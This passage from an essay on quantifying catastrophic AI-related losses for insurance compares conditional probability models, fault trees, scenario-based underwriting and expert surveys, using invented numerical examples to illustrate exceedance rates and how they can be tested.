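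Multiplying the factors is safe only if each estimate takes account of the others. Suppose half the attempts come from skilled attackers, who succeed 1.8 percent of the time and would cause a $10 billion loss in 9 percent of successes. The other half come from unskilled attackers, for whom the figures are 0.2 and 1 percent. The averages are still 1 and 5 percent, but the true rate of such losses is one in 61 years, because the attackers who succeed are mostly the skilled ones. Bayesian networks handle this by making the probability of each stage of an attack depend on the earlier stages. But they need many probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated ones.

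Nuclear engineers use fault trees, which break a large accident into the smaller failures that could combine to cause it. Fault trees work when engineers can list the ways a plant can fail. A general-purpose AI system is used in open-ended settings and can fail in ways its developers haven't listed, so a fault tree for it will probably be incomplete.

Carpenter and colleagues start from the marked point process described above and propose a way to fill the gaps. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes that have not happened, and insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The two groups repeat the exercise and refine the list. Their precedent is a US government programme for terrorism insurance, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta that spreads radioactive caesium.

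The exceedance rate is the sum, over all scenarios, of each scenario's rate multiplied by the chance that its loss exceeds x. In an invented example, underwriters might expect a failure at a major AI provider once in 20 years, with a 30 percent chance that it costs more than $10 billion. They might expect an AI-assisted attack on a power grid once in 50 years, with a 20 percent chance of exceeding that loss, and an AI-assisted biological attack once in 1,000 years, with a 90 percent chance. Together, these scenarios produce a loss above $10 billion about once in 50 years, and the provider failure accounts for three quarters of that rate. When one scenario's probability changes, it is clear which part of the tail has changed, which isn't possible with a fitted power law.

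The main weakness is that the total omits events nobody has imagined, so it will be too low if the other estimates are right. Vivid stories may also push estimates up. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain excessive pessimism too, because a detailed scenario can reveal how many unlikely things would have to happen together. Keeping the writers separate from the underwriters should help prevent people from judging the probability of scenarios they invented.

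Surveying experts is quicker than building these models, but the answers are harder to check. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks. The experts judged that, if current practices continued, 18 of the risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than 1 million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A 10 percent chance in five years equals one event in about 47 years. In the illustration above, the heavier tail produces a loss above $100 billion once in 200 years for all AI events combined. The comparison is rough, because the experts could also count deaths and intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues treat the figures as summaries of belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

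Underwriters' estimates are easier to test because they also imply how often smaller losses should occur. If the illustration's heavier tail is right, there should be about six losses above $100 million in five years, compared with 2.5 if α is still 1.0. Under the heavier tail, there would be two or fewer such losses only about one time in twenty, so seeing so few would be a good reason to lower the estimates.
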